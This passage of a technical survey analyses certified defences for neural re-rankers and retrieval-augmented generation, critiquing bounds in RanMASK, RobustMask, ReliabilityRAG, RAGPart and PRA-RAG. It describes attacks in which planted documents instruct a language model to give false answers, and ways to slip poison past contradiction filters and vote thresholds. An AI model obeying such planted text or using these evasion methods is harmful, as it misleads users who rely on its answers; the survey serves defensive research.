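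Interval bounds work better for some networks that read a text word by word and keep a running summary of fixed size. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove that for some of these networks, including Mamba, carrying the summary forward does not loosen the bounds, however long the text is. The bounds can still be loose within each step. Their certificates are for classifiers, not rankers.

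### What the theorem requires

The synonym table must be known and complete, an assumption that critics of CertDR find unrealistic. Research on classifiers still relies on it. *S-GBT* (2026), for example, defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours among word vectors. Ye and colleagues mention covering unlisted words by adding an "unknown word" token to every synonym set, but they did not test this.

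The table must also be symmetric, so if it lists "rapid" as a synonym of "fast", it must also list "fast" as a synonym of "rapid". Symmetry ensures that a word and its synonyms belong to the same group when the defender builds the perturbation table, although the inequality does not depend on it.

A word and its synonyms must have perturbation sets of equal size. Suppose T_fast contains only "fast", while T_rapid contains "fast" and three other words. If an attacker replaces "fast" with "rapid", the overlap is 1 and the penalty is 0, because T_rapid contains everything in T_fast. But three-quarters of the attacked document's copies are new, so its average score could rise by as much as 0.75. SAFER prevents this by giving all the words in a group sets of the same size. Wu and colleagues say their own table lists each word's nearest neighbours, which is safe only if every word has enough neighbours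 or if they also used SAFER's groups.

Finally, the random copies alter only the document, so each certificate applies to only one exact query and its list of candidates. A certificate for "how long does passport renewal take" gives no guarantee for "passport renewal time", even if both queries return the same five pages in the same order.

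## Certifying a ranking by random masking

CertDR's guarantee covers only the words in its synonym table. Random masking needs no table because it hides words instead of substituting synonyms. The system makes many copies of a document, replaces most words in each copy with a neutral marker, and averages the copies' scores. A copy that hides every word the attacker changed is identical to a copy of the original with the same positions masked, so the attack has no effect on its score, whatever the new words are.

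The defender then needs to know only how often a changed word stays visible. Suppose a document has T words, each copy keeps k of them at random, and the attacker has changed R. There are C(T, k) ways to choose k words from T, and C(T − R, k) of these avoid all the changed words. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k).

The text "Our couriers deliver passports overnight" has ten possible masked copies that keep two words. If an attacker changes one word, six of those copies hide it and four show it, so Δ is 0.4.

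### From pixels to words

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced the method for image classifiers. The method blanks out all but k randomly chosen pixels of an image, repeats this many times and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. Changing R pixels can shift a class's share of the votes by at most Δ, so it cannot change the winning class if that class's share is above 0.5 + Δ.

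On MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, keeping 45 pixels gave about 97% accuracy and a median certificate of eight changed pixels. For eight changed pixels, Δ is about 0.38, so the winning digit needs about 88% of the votes to be certified. Keeping only five pixels cut accuracy to about 32%.

BERT suits this method because it was pretrained to predict masked words. Levine and Feizi had to invent a code for a missing pixel, distinct from every colour, but BERT already has a marker for a missing word. Zeng and colleagues used this marker in RanMASK, a certified text classifier trained on masked texts.

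How much masking a classifier can tolerate depends on the task. In classifying news by topic, RanMASK's accuracy fell from 96.2% with 40% of words masked to 91.1% with 90% masked. On SST2, where the task is to label opinions as positive or negative, it fell from 92.4% with 30% masked to 49.6% with 90% masked, which is no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues explain that an opinion may depend on a single word such as "love", which heavy masking hides in most copies.

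Masking also helped against real attacks. TextFooler, a synonym attack, reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy on news topics to 15.8%. Under the same attack, RanMASK with 90% masking kept 55.1% accuracy when it used majority voting and 42.7% when it averaged the classifier's raw scores.

Zeng and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the way the attack searches. TextFooler looks for words whose replacement slightly lowers the score of the right class, but a majority vote often doesn't change, so the attack gets stuck. This can make a weak defence look strong. In a test on BERT, masking only 5% of the words left 68.6% accuracy with voting but 13.2% with averaging. The choice between voting and averaging also reverses the comparison with SAFER, the synonym method behind CertDR. With averaging, RanMASK at 90% masking kept 47.3% accuracy and SAFER kept 26.1%, but with voting RanMASK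 kept 51.9% and SAFER 78.6%. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging for research on whether a defence works.

### A likely counting error

The number of changed words that Zeng and colleagues certify a ranking against appears to be one too high. As printed, their procedure raises this number until the test fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed.

The reported results fit this reading. With 40% of the words masked, a single changed word is visible in about 60% of copies, so even a unanimous vote leaves only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, below the required 0.5. Yet the paper reports a median certificate of one word at this masking rate. *MaskPure* (2024), which estimates the certificate the same way, reports one word even at 10% masking, where Δ is about 0.9.

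If this reading is right, the main result is four words instead of five for news topics, and one word instead of two for SST2. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK on the news collection with 80%, 90% and 95% masking. Their medians were two, four and four words, each one word lower than the original figure. They trained their own classifiers, so the agreement supports the reading but does not prove it.

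### The bound for a ranker

*RobustMask*, by Liu and colleagues, applies masking to re-ranking. For a fixed query, let g(d) be the average score of document d over all possible masks, with every score between 0 and 1. The attacker turns d into d′ by changing R words.

A share 1 − Δ of the masks hides all the changed words, and under these masks d and d′ get the same score. Only the remaining share Δ can make a difference, so

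g(d′) − g(d) = Δ (β − β₀),

where β is the average score of the attacked copies that show a changed word, and β₀ is the average score of the original document under the same masks. Since β₀ cannot be negative and β cannot exceed 1,

g(d′) ≤ g(d) + βΔ ≤ g(d) + Δ.

A ranked list is therefore certified against R changes if the document at position K scores more than g(d) + Δ for every document d below it. As in CertDR, the defender subtracts the penalty only once.

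The theorem in *RobustMask* has a different penalty, αβΔ, with α = 1 / C(T, k). Here α is the probability of drawing any one particular mask. The proof needs to add up the scores under all the masks that show a changed word, each weighted by α. There are Δ × C(T, k) such masks and their average score is β, so the sum is

α × Δ × C(T, k) × β = βΔ.

The printed proof multiplies by α again after Δ has already taken the probability of the masks into account.

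A two-word document shows that the printed bound is false. Suppose the attacker changes "courier offers" to "renewal offers", and each masked copy keeps one word. The ranker gives a score of 1 to a copy containing "renewal" and 0 to any other copy. The average score is 0 for the original document and 1/2 for the attacked one, because "renewal" appears in one of the two possible copies. Here α and Δ are both 1/2 and β is 1, so the printed bound allows a rise of only 1/4.

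The error grows quickly with length. For a 58-word passage with six words kept, α is about one in 40 million, which makes the printed penalty practically zero. Almost any gap between two scores would then certify a list against an attacker who replaces every word in a document. That attacker could paste in the top result's text, if it has the same length, and get the same score.

Liu and colleagues posted the paper in December 2025, and its public record listed only the first version in January 2026. There appears to be no released code or published reply, so it is unclear whether the experiments used the printed formula or a corrected one.

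### The score the defender cannot see

Removing α repairs the theorem, but the defender still needs a value for β. Liu and colleagues say their certificate is stricter than Levine and Feizi's because they estimate β instead of setting it to 1, but their estimate is not a safe upper limit.

The idea comes from Zeng and colleagues, who use β for a different quantity. In classification, an attacker tries to lower the score of the right class, and the most that score can fall depends on the scores of masked copies of the original text. The defender can measure these because they have the original text. In ranking, the attacker tries to raise a low score, so β depends on masked copies of the attacked text, which the defender has not seen.

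*RobustMask* defines β on the attacked document, but its printed procedure estimates β from the unaltered one. The procedure picks R random positions, treats them as attacked without changing their words, and averages the scores of the masked copies that leave at least one of them visible. For a low-ranked document this gives a low β, although a successful attack would make β high.

Liu and colleagues support the estimate with an experiment on 100 examples. Once the number of changed positions was large enough, the estimated β was almost identical to the document's ordinary average score. Zeng and colleagues had found the same for classifiers. But this result follows from arithmetic and provides no evidence about attacks. Every copy keeps exactly k words, so a random choice of R positions is equally likely to touch any of the copies. Averaging over many such choices weights every copy equally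 and produces the ordinary average for any ranker, however easy it is to fool. The small differences in the experiments are sampling noise.

Using g(d) in place of β changes the test to

g(d_K) ≥ g(d) × (1 + Δ),

where d_K is the document at position K. Since Δ is never more than 1, the test passes for any number of changes if the document at position K scores at least twice as much as d. If we treat the invented passport scores as masked averages, page C has 0.70 and page E has 0.31. Twice 0.31 is 0.62, so the test would declare page C safe from page E even if the attacker rewrote all of page E.

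The estimate of β causes less error in classification. Zeng and colleagues also average over random positions, so their β can be too low when an attacker picks the most important ones. But they certify texts on which the vote is nearly unanimous, where β is close to 1 anyway. For a class with 95% of the votes, their test allows Δ to reach 0.47, compared with 0.45 for the safe test.

As with CertDR, a proof that uses only a document's average score must allow for the worst possible ranker, which here means setting β to 1. For any document with g(d) ≤ 1 − Δ, some ranker gives 0 to all the original copies that show the words in question and 1 to their attacked versions, which raises the average by exactly Δ.

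### What the sound bound can certify

The table gives Δ for an average MS MARCO passage of 58 words. With β set to 1, Δ is the score gap needed for a certificate.

| Words masked | Words kept | 1 word changed | 3 words changed | 17 words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 23 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 6 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| All but one | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

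In the passport example with K = 3, the gap between page C and page D is 0.18. If both pages below the cut-off have 58 words, 90% masking certifies the list against one changed word. It does not certify the list against two, because their penalty of 0.20 is larger than the gap. Adding the allowance for sampling error that Wu and colleagues used would remove the one-word certificate too, because 0.10 + 0.086 is more than 0.18. The printed *RobustMask* procedure makes no such allowance and compares the estimated averages directly.

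The abstract of *RobustMask* says that the method certifies over 20% of the candidates in the top ten against changes to up to 30% of their content, which is about 17 words in a 58-word passage. At 90% masking, the sound bound then requires a gap of 0.89, so with K = 10 all of the top ten would have to score at least 0.89 and all others at most 0.11. Such lists are probably rare, because MS MARCO marks only about one relevant passage per query. Even if each copy keeps a single word, the gap has to be at least 0.29, and a ranker given one word at a time could hardly judge relevance. The abstract's claim does not follow from a correct version of the theorem, and the sound bound makes it implausible.

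Liu and colleagues found that the certified robust query rate (CRQ) fell as they masked more words, because relevance became harder to judge. Under the sound bound, however, light masking gives the weakest certificates. With 10% of the words masked, a single changed word requires a gap of 0.90. A high CRQ at light masking therefore also suggests that the experiments used a much smaller penalty.

The top-10 CRQ of 58% is therefore even harder to compare with CertDR's 9.5%, which covers a different perturbation set but is based on a valid theorem. The 58% also does not correspond to a fixed number of changed words, since Liu and colleagues separately report the average number they could certify.

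Measuring an attack as a share of the text is also a problem because the same share is harder to certify in a longer document. With 90% masking and 30% of the words changed, the penalty Δ is 0.52 for a 20-word text and 0.89 for a 58-word one. *RobustMask* checks only the document directly below position K and assumes the penalty is the same for every document ranked lower. A longer document further down could have a larger penalty, so a sound test has to check each one separately.

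### Results against four attacks

Masking can make a ranker harder to attack even if the proof fails, and the attack experiments do not depend on the theorem. Liu and colleagues tested masked versions of BERT and the dense retriever BGE with the same queries and four attacks they used on the adversarially trained rankers. The table again shows the percentage of attacks that moved a document into the top 10 and, after the slash, the top 20.

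| Ranker and masking | Keyword stuffing | Semantic collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 92.9 / 95.2 | 51.2 / 70.7 | 29.3 / 24.4 | 78.6 / 85.7 |
| BERT, 30% | 64.3 / 81.0 | 31.7 / 43.9 | 12.2 / 9.8 | 38.1 / 28.6 |
| BERT, 60% | 33.3 / 57.1 | 22.0 / 41.5 | 14.6 / 26.8 | 33.3 / 23.8 |
| BERT, 90% | 11.9 / 38.1 | 9.8 / 26.8 | 9.8 / 24.4 | 23.8 / 21.4 |
| BGE, none | 97.6 / 97.6 | 68.3 / 53.6 | 31.7 / 24.4 | 35.7 / 30.9 |
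| BGE, 30% | 83.3 / 83.3 | 36.9 / 26.8 | 4.9 / 7.3 | 21.9 / 7.3 |
| BGE, 60% | 14.3 / 33.3 | 4.9 / 7.3 | 2.4 / 2.4 | 2.4 / 0.0 |
| BGE, 90% | 0.0 / 2.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Heavier masking usually gave better protection. On BERT, 90% masking cut the top-ten success rate of keyword stuffing from 92.9% to 11.9%, compared with 57.1% for the best adversarially trained ranker in the same experiments. The PAT attack was an exception. With 60% or 90% masking on BERT, it moved documents into the top 20 at least as often as it did with no defence.

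These results have the same weaknesses as those for the adversarially trained rankers. They cover few attacks, and some top-10 figures are higher than the corresponding top-20 figures. For PRADA on BERT, the top-10 figure is higher at all three masking rates.

*RobustMask* also states in its introduction that the method reduced PRADA's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7%, but neither number is in the results tables. The 57.4% figure matches the rate that Wu and colleagues reported for CertDR on passages, where any rise in rank counted as a success. If that is its source, the comparison mixes two definitions of success.

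Liu and colleagues do not report an attack designed for the masked ranker. An obvious one would repeat the same useful word. With 90% masking, a query word placed once in a 58-word passage is visible in 10% of the masked copies, and a word placed three times is visible at least once in 28%. Three words is about the most that the experiments allowed.

### The cost in ranking quality

BGE with 90% masking kept every attack out of the top ten, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing how well it ranked ordinary documents. A system that ignored the text and always returned results in the same order would also block every attack. In their main table, Liu and colleagues report clean scores only for BERT at 30% and 60% masking.

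Training with masking barely changed the ranker's score. On MS MARCO, its MRR@10 (on a 100-point scale) was 34.3 when trained without masking, 34.0 with 30% masking and 34.1 with 60%. CertDR scored 31.9 on the same test. A standard BERT re-ranker scored 35.2, so part of the loss relative to BERT comes from the way Liu and colleagues trained their ranker, not from masking.

However, the MS MARCO scores probably don't measure the defended system. Liu and colleagues attribute the small losses to training the ranker on masked text and testing it on clean data without masks. They also say that averaging over many copies took too long for the MS MARCO queries, so they compared the averaged rankers only on TREC DL 2019. The 34.1 therefore seems to be the score of a ranker that trained on masked text but read full passages in the test. The defended ranker sees only 40% of the words at a time and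 may rank less well.

On the 43 judged queries of TREC DL 2019, Liu and colleagues report that the averaged BERT ranker was slightly worse than the unmasked one in most settings. Using 50, 100 or 200 copies made little difference. This is better evidence that moderate masking does little harm to ranking quality, but the test was small and did not include BGE.

The loss is probably larger at 90%, because masking hides useful words as often as it hides the attacker's. If a 58-word passage answers the passport query with the phrase "takes ten weeks", all three words are visible together in 35% of copies at 30% masking, 6% at 60%, and fewer than one copy in 1,500 at 90%. BERT can often guess a missing word from its context, but it cannot recover a fact that only this passage contains. Zeng and colleagues' results show that the effect depends heavily on the task, and nobody appears to have measured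 whether masking affects search more like it affects recognising topics or recognising opinions.

### Insertions and deletions

A masking certificate does not cover inserted words. *RS-Del* solves this for classifiers by deleting words at random instead of masking them. Masked copies keep a marker for each missing word, so the remaining words stay in their positions. Without these markers, two texts of different lengths can produce the same copy.

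Suppose the system deletes each word with probability p, and the attacker inserts r words. With probability pʳ, a copy loses all the inserted words, and what remains is an ordinary random copy of the original. The other copies can score at most 1. If g(d) now stands for the average score over these shortened copies, then

g(d′) ≤ pʳ g(d) + 1 − pʳ.

If the attacker replaces r words instead, the copies that lose all the replacements contribute at most g(d), which gives

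g(d′) ≤ g(d) + 1 − pʳ.

The general theorem of Huang and colleagues implies that this second limit also covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements. Their theorem is about a classifier's votes, but the argument works for any average of scores between 0 and 1.

Covering edits other than replacements would barely change the penalty. When p is 0.9, the penalty is 0.10 for one edit, 0.27 for three and 0.83 for 17. Masking 90% of a 58-word passage gives penalties of 0.10, 0.28 and 0.89 for the same numbers of edits, but protects only against replacements.

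An attacker who can only insert words is easier to stop. In the passport example, four inserted words can raise page D's score from 0.52 to at most 0.69, which is below page C's 0.70, while five can raise it to 0.72. Ignoring sampling error, the list would therefore be certified against four inserted words but only one replacement. A typical PAT phrase has about six words, so the certificate would still not cover it.

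No published work appears to have applied these certificates to ranking. Random deletion is a better candidate than the method of Zhang and colleagues, whose certificates do not cover even one edited word in texts of ordinary length. Huang and colleagues also found that deletion is about three times as fast as masking, because the model processes shorter texts.

The effect on ranking quality of deleting words instead of masking them is unknown. Huang and colleagues found that deletion gave higher accuracy than masking on four collections of longer texts, but when they removed at least 90% of the words, masking did better on news items averaging 38 words. MS MARCO passages are not much longer than those news items.

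A classifier with a wider certificate can still do worse against a real attack. An attack called Clare, which can insert words as well as replace them, left the masked classifier with 77.3% accuracy on the news items and the deletion classifier with 67.9%, even though only the deletion classifier's certificate covers insertions. Huang and colleagues suggest that speed explains this. Each attack had a time limit, and the faster deletion classifier answered an average of 8,891 queries from the attacker, compared with 4,253 for the masked one.

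Search results also vary in length, and a single deletion rate suits some documents better than others. At 90%, a ten-word snippet keeps one word on average, while a 1,000-word document keeps 100. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate for longer texts so that copies keep a similar number of words. Its proof accounts for attackers who change a text's deletion rate by changing its length. Compared with fixed rates on four text classification tasks, the method increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50% and reduced accuracy on clean text by no more than two percentage points.

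Attacks that add a whole sentence remain a problem because 20 inserted words bring the penalty close to 1. *RS-Del* can treat a block of text as one unit, so a ranker could delete whole sentences at random and count an added sentence as a single edit. With p at 0.9, the penalty would again be 0.10. This might work for long web pages, but 73% of the copies of a three-sentence passage would be empty.

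## Certificates that limit the number of poisoned documents

A word-level certificate limits how much an attacker can change each document. A certificate for a RAG system can instead limit how many of the retrieved documents the attacker controls, and allow any text in those. If the system retrieves k documents, the perturbation set contains every list that differs from the clean list in at most k′ documents. This covers corpus poisoning, because an attacker who gets two planted pages into a list of ten pushes out two of the original pages, which counts as two replacements.

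A ranker cannot reliably exclude planted pages that copy good ones, so most of these certificates protect a later step, such as the selection of documents used to produce the answer, or the answer.

### A majority vote among ten pages

Suppose a system retrieves ten pages for the query "how long does passport renewal take", has a language model answer from each page separately, and returns the most common answer. The correct answer is ten weeks, but the attacker's pages give three weeks.

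| Retrieved pages | "Ten weeks" | "Three weeks" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten honest pages, all with the answer | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The same list with two hostile pages | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| The same list with six hostile pages | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Ten honest pages, three with the answer | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| The same list with two hostile pages, worst case | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Let n₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer in the clean list and n₂ the number for the runner-up. Each hostile page can take one vote from the leader and give one to a rival, so the leader is certain to win if

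n₁ − n₂ > 2k′.

A 10–0 vote is safe against up to four poisoned documents, but a 3–0 vote is safe against only one.

The smaller lead may be closer to what real searches produce. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) retrieved Google results for three question collections and found that, on average, only 19% to 31% of the documents for a question contained the right answer word for word. Some of the others may have given it in different words.

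### RobustRAG: combining separate answers

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which uses a vote of this kind. The language model reads each passage, or each small group of passages, separately and can reply "I don't know". Free-text answers rarely match exactly, so RobustRAG has two methods for counting smaller units instead.

The first counts keywords. Suppose the system keeps keywords that occur in at least five of ten answers, and the language model writes the final answer from those. Two poisoned pages can change any keyword's count by at most two, so "ten weeks", with a clean count of ten, is always kept, and "three weeks", with a clean count of zero, never is. Keywords with clean counts from three to six may or may not be kept, so a certificate has to hold for every combination of them.

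The second method builds the answer one word at a time. For each word, the system averages the probabilities the model produces from each page separately, then measures the gap between the two most likely words. If the average covers ten pages, each hostile page can reduce the top word's lead by at most 0.2, because it can lower that word's average by 0.1 and raise another word's by 0.1. Two hostile pages therefore cannot overturn a lead of more than 0.4.

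The guarantee covers the answer to a particular question, not the ranking, and applies for a stated number of hostile passages. A hostile page may rank first even while the guarantee holds.

Reducing documents to keywords loses much of their content. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 out of 100 for writing short biographies from ten unpoisoned documents, but 61.2 with the keyword version of RobustRAG.

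### ReliabilityRAG: the largest consistent set

ReliabilityRAG first selects documents, then gives the selected ones to the language model together. To make the selection, the language model answers the question from each document separately, and the system drops documents that yield "I don't know". A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. Ten documents require checking 45 pairs and 1,024 possible sets.

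The guarantee is that the selected set contains no hostile document. In the simplest case, the contradiction model makes no mistakes, all honest documents agree, and every hostile document contradicts every honest one. The honest documents then form one consistent set, and no consistent set can contain both kinds. If fewer than half of the documents are hostile, the honest documents are the largest consistent set, so the system selects them. For example, if two of ten documents are hostile, the system keeps the eight honest ones. If six are hostile and support the same false answer, it keeps those six and discards the four honest ones.

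A second theorem allows for mistakes by the contradiction model but lowers the limit to a fifth of the documents. If the error rates are low enough, the chance of selecting no hostile document approaches one as the list grows. However, the rate of false contradictions must be below 1/(2m) for m honest documents, which is 6.3% for eight and 3.1% for 16, so longer lists require a more accurate model.

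Shen and colleagues simulated shorter lists, with error rates of 5% for false contradictions and 20% or 40% for missed ones. The risk of selecting a hostile document stayed near zero with up to about three hostile documents in a list of ten, or seven in a list of 20. These error rates do not meet the theorem's conditions, so the simulation is evidence separate from the proof.

Both the proof and the simulation assume that the model's errors on different pairs are independent, which is doubtful. Unpoisoned documents tend to contain the same answer, so if the model wrongly accepts a malicious answer when comparing it with one of them, it will probably do the same with the others.

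In both theorems, the hostile share is also a fraction of the relevant documents only. If three of ten retrieved pages contain the answer and the attacker adds two more, the hostile share is two of the five relevant pages rather than two of the ten retrieved.

The experiments were still encouraging. The table shows the percentage of 500 questions from Natural Questions that the system answered correctly when it retrieved ten documents. In the attacked lists, one document contained an instruction for the language model to give a false answer.

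| Language model and list | No defence | RobustRAG, keywords | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no attack | 56.2 | 46.4 | 60.0 |
| Mistral-7B, hostile document first | 40.0 | 44.4 | 54.8 |
| Mistral-7B, hostile document tenth | 13.6 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no attack | 66.6 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, hostile document first | 31.2 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, hostile document tenth | 41.0 | 59.4 | 65.4 |

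ReliabilityRAG also kept nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's score for biographies, at 80.1.

### Weighting documents by rank

Checking every possible set takes too long for lists much longer than 20 documents. For these, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random samples of two documents, generates an answer from each, and looks for the largest consistent set of samples. Each document has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, so higher-ranked documents are more likely to be sampled.

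This certificate assumes a limit on the total weight of the hostile documents, η, rather than on their number. A sample of two documents contains no hostile document with probability (1 − η)², or 81% if η is 0.1. With 20 such samples, the probability that at least half are clean is at least 97.9%.

In a list of 50, the first document alone has a weight of about 0.1, so this calculation applies to a single hostile document in first place. If the attacker holds the first two places, the guaranteed probability falls to about 62%. A document in last place has a weight of only 0.0006.

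One hostile page in first place did far more damage than the calculation suggests. It reached the selected set for 61.4% of questions, compared with 0.8% for a hostile page in last place. Removing irrelevant documents probably explains much of this. If only about a quarter of the honest documents remain, the hostile page's weight rises from 0.1 to about 0.3. A sample then has only a 49% chance of being clean, and the guarantee no longer applies.

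Shen and colleagues also tested an attack that exploits the comparison of answers. In the passport example, the hostile page would make the language model answer "ten weeks or three weeks", which the contradiction model rarely flags as contradicting "ten weeks". When ranked first, such pages reached the selected set for 72.4% of questions. Accuracy was no lower than under the ordinary attack (57.8% compared with 55.2%), because the language model often chose the correct half of the answer when other documents supported it. A better attack might avoid this weakness.

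### An outside test with five hostile passages in ten

Kumar and Sahaym tested a contradiction filter modelled on ReliabilityRAG in their comparison of RAG filters. On general questions, it missed 93.5% of the poisoned passages and removed 45.8% of the clean ones. On three specialist collections, it missed between 79.3% and 100% of the poisoned passages.

These results do not contradict the theorems, because each general question came with five clean and five poisoned passages, while the guarantees allow at most two poisoned documents in ten with an imperfect contradiction model and four with a perfect one. With five passages on each side, a search for the largest consistent set will not necessarily select the clean ones. It may well select the poisoned ones, which all support the same false answer.

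The filter was also a re-implementation that used a small model to compare passages. It appears to have skipped the step in which a language model answers from each document, which also removes irrelevant documents. The test therefore gives little information about how well the original system works within its limits. It does show that a standard attack can exceed those limits, because PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question by design.

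Shen and colleagues ran tests with up to four poisoned documents in ten, after replacing irrelevant documents with reworded copies of relevant ones. With four poisoned documents, ReliabilityRAG still answered about 52% of questions about recent news correctly, compared with about 26% for RobustRAG. The replacement made these lists easier to defend than most real ones, because every unpoisoned document contained the answer.

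### RAGPart: splitting each document

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG run the language model once for each document or sample. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object to the amount of computation this takes and to the assumption that a single document is enough to answer a question. Their two defences work on the retriever instead.

RAGPart splits each document into N parts and computes a vector for each part. It then averages the vectors in every combination of a fixed number of parts. For example, choosing three parts out of five gives ten combinations, and so ten searchable versions of the collection. The system searches all ten and keeps the documents that appear in the most result lists.

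The guarantee concerns which documents the system retrieves. It assumes that the ten searches would return the same documents if there were no attack, and that a combination with only one poisoned part is harmless because averaging dilutes the poison. If one hostile document has b poisoned parts and each combination has m parts, it stays out of the results when

C(N, m) − C(N − b, m) − b × C(N − b, m − 1) < ½ C(N, m).

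The left-hand side counts the combinations with at least two poisoned parts. Pathmanathan and colleagues tabulate the values of N and m that satisfy this condition for two and three poisoned parts. With combinations of three parts, the condition requires at least five parts in total if two are poisoned, and at least seven if three are. If a single poisoned part were enough to spoil a combination, at least 11 parts would be needed with two poisoned, and even 15 would be too few with three.

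Those tables cover one hostile document. For n hostile documents, the paper replaces the ½ with 1/(n + 1), which gives the following minimum numbers of parts, again for combinations of three.

| Hostile documents | Two poisoned parts in each | Three poisoned parts in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 11 |

Extra hostile documents add little to the N that RAGPart requires, but its guarantee holds only when few parts of a document are poisoned. It therefore suits triggers hidden in a few places in an otherwise irrelevant document. An attacker who writes a whole document can poison every part of it, and then no value of N is large enough. The paper acknowledges that its defences cannot stop a text such as "The capital of France is Berlin", which really is similar to the question.

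RAGMask has no such guarantee. It hides short stretches of each retrieved document in turn, removes the stretches whose absence sharply lowers the document's similarity to the query, and ranks the documents again. In tests with four retrievers and two collections, RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced the success of all four attacks, including one that inserted the query into irrelevant documents. RAGPart blocked slightly more attacks than RAGMask but kept fewer of the relevant results.

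### PRA-RAG: a ball around most combinations

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, return to counting whole documents. Their system forms every combination of n documents from the K it has retrieved and represents each combination as a vector. It then finds the combination whose vector is at the centre of the smallest ball containing more than half of these vectors, and averages the vectors of the documents in that combination.

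The theorem limits how far poisoning can move the centre. Suppose a ball of radius R around the clean centre still contains more than half of the combinations after the attack. The new smallest ball also contains more than half, so the two balls must share at least one combination. The new ball's radius is no larger than R, so the centres are at most 2R apart. The faster approximation used in practice raises the limit to three times its estimated radius. The paper measures distance as an angle, and no two directions are more than 180 degrees apart, so this limit rules out no movement once the estimated radius reaches 60 degrees.

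For the argument to work, combinations without any hostile document must be in the majority:

C(K − k′, n) > ½ C(K, n).

With ten documents, two hostile documents leave 28 of the 45 possible pairs clean, which is enough for a majority, but three leave only 21. With groups of three, the limit falls to one hostile document. Larger groups therefore reduce the number of hostile documents the system can tolerate.

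The guarantee does not cover the ranking or the answer. Two passages that differ only in whether they say "ten weeks" or "three weeks" may have very similar vectors, so the answer could be false even if the centre moves only slightly. The evidence that the defence protects answers comes from experiments. On MS MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and an attack success rate of 1%.

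### Who could know the number of hostile documents

The defender cannot tell from a list of search results how many of its pages an attacker controls. They therefore have to choose a value for k′, and the guarantee holds only if the attacker controls at most k′ of the pages.

Shen and colleagues defend the assumption for web search by arguing that search engine developers have worked for more than two decades to resist manipulation, so an attacker should find it hard to take many of the top places. They add that an accurate and robust defence is impossible without some limit. A defence indeed cannot identify a false answer from the documents alone if most of them support it. Tan and colleagues argue that heavily poisoning a database would be difficult and prohibitively expensive.

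The argument about cost is weaker than it looks, because the attacker needs a large share of one result list, not of the database. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a version of Natural Questions with 2,681,468 documents. Five planted passages are about 0.0002% of that collection but can fill half of a list of ten results.

The argument from search engines is stronger, but it makes the certificate depend on a ranking stage that attackers can also manipulate. Commercial search engines can use signals besides the text, such as a site's reputation, which a planted page cannot easily copy. A company's internal document store or a public forum may lack comparable protection. One attacker can also publish under several names, so limiting the number of attackers would not limit the number of documents.

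*RAGSentinel* (2026) discards documents whose representations inside a language model are far from those of the others. Like earlier guarantees, its guarantee requires most documents to be unpoisoned, and the paper leaves higher proportions of poisoned documents to future work.

ReliabilityRAG can also remove a correct document when none of the documents are poisoned. If the waiting time for a passport rose from six weeks to ten yesterday, and only the passport office's own page is up to date, the outdated pages form the largest consistent set. ReliabilityRAG would then remove the one correct page.

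## Using these defences in a working search system

A search system indexes pages before anyone searches. When somebody asks "how long does passport renewal take", it fetches candidate pages, re-ranks them and perhaps writes an answer while the user waits. The defences act at different steps and have different requirements.

| Step | Defence | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing pages | Perplexity or spam filter | A threshold set on honest pages |
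| Fetching candidates | Adversarially trained retriever | Example attacks, and new vectors for the whole collection after each retraining |
| Re-ranking | Adversarially trained re-ranker | Example attacks, but no extra time per search |
| Re-ranking | CertDR | A synonym table and 1,000 altered copies of each candidate |
| Re-ranking | RobustMask | A corrected bound and 50 to 200 masked copies of each candidate |
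| Writing the answer | RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG | Answers from separate documents or small groups, and a limit on hostile documents |

### The cost of averaging

An ordinary re-ranker runs once for each candidate, so 100 candidates take 100 model passes. RobustMask, by Liu and colleagues, averages the scores of 50, 100 or 200 masked copies of each candidate, which takes 5,000 to 20,000 passes. CertDR uses 1,000 copies of each candidate, which takes 100,000 passes. If a server could score 1,000 query-document pairs a second, re-ranking would take 0.1 seconds without a defence, 5 to 20 seconds with RobustMask and 100 seconds with CertDR. More processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

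Liu and colleagues describe RobustMask's overhead as low but give no timings. They did not test the averaged ranker on MS MARCO because it would have taken too much computation. The test set has 6,980 queries with 1,000 candidates each, so averaging only 50 copies of each candidate would take 349 million passes through the ranker.

Although 50 copies of each page may be enough to sort results, certifying them requires an allowance for sampling error. The formula used for CertDR gives an allowance of 0.38 with 50 copies and 0.19 with 200. In the passport example, the gap between pages C and D is 0.18, so neither number is enough to certify the list, even with no penalty for changed words. Certifying it against one changed word at 90% masking would take about 1,260 copies of each page.

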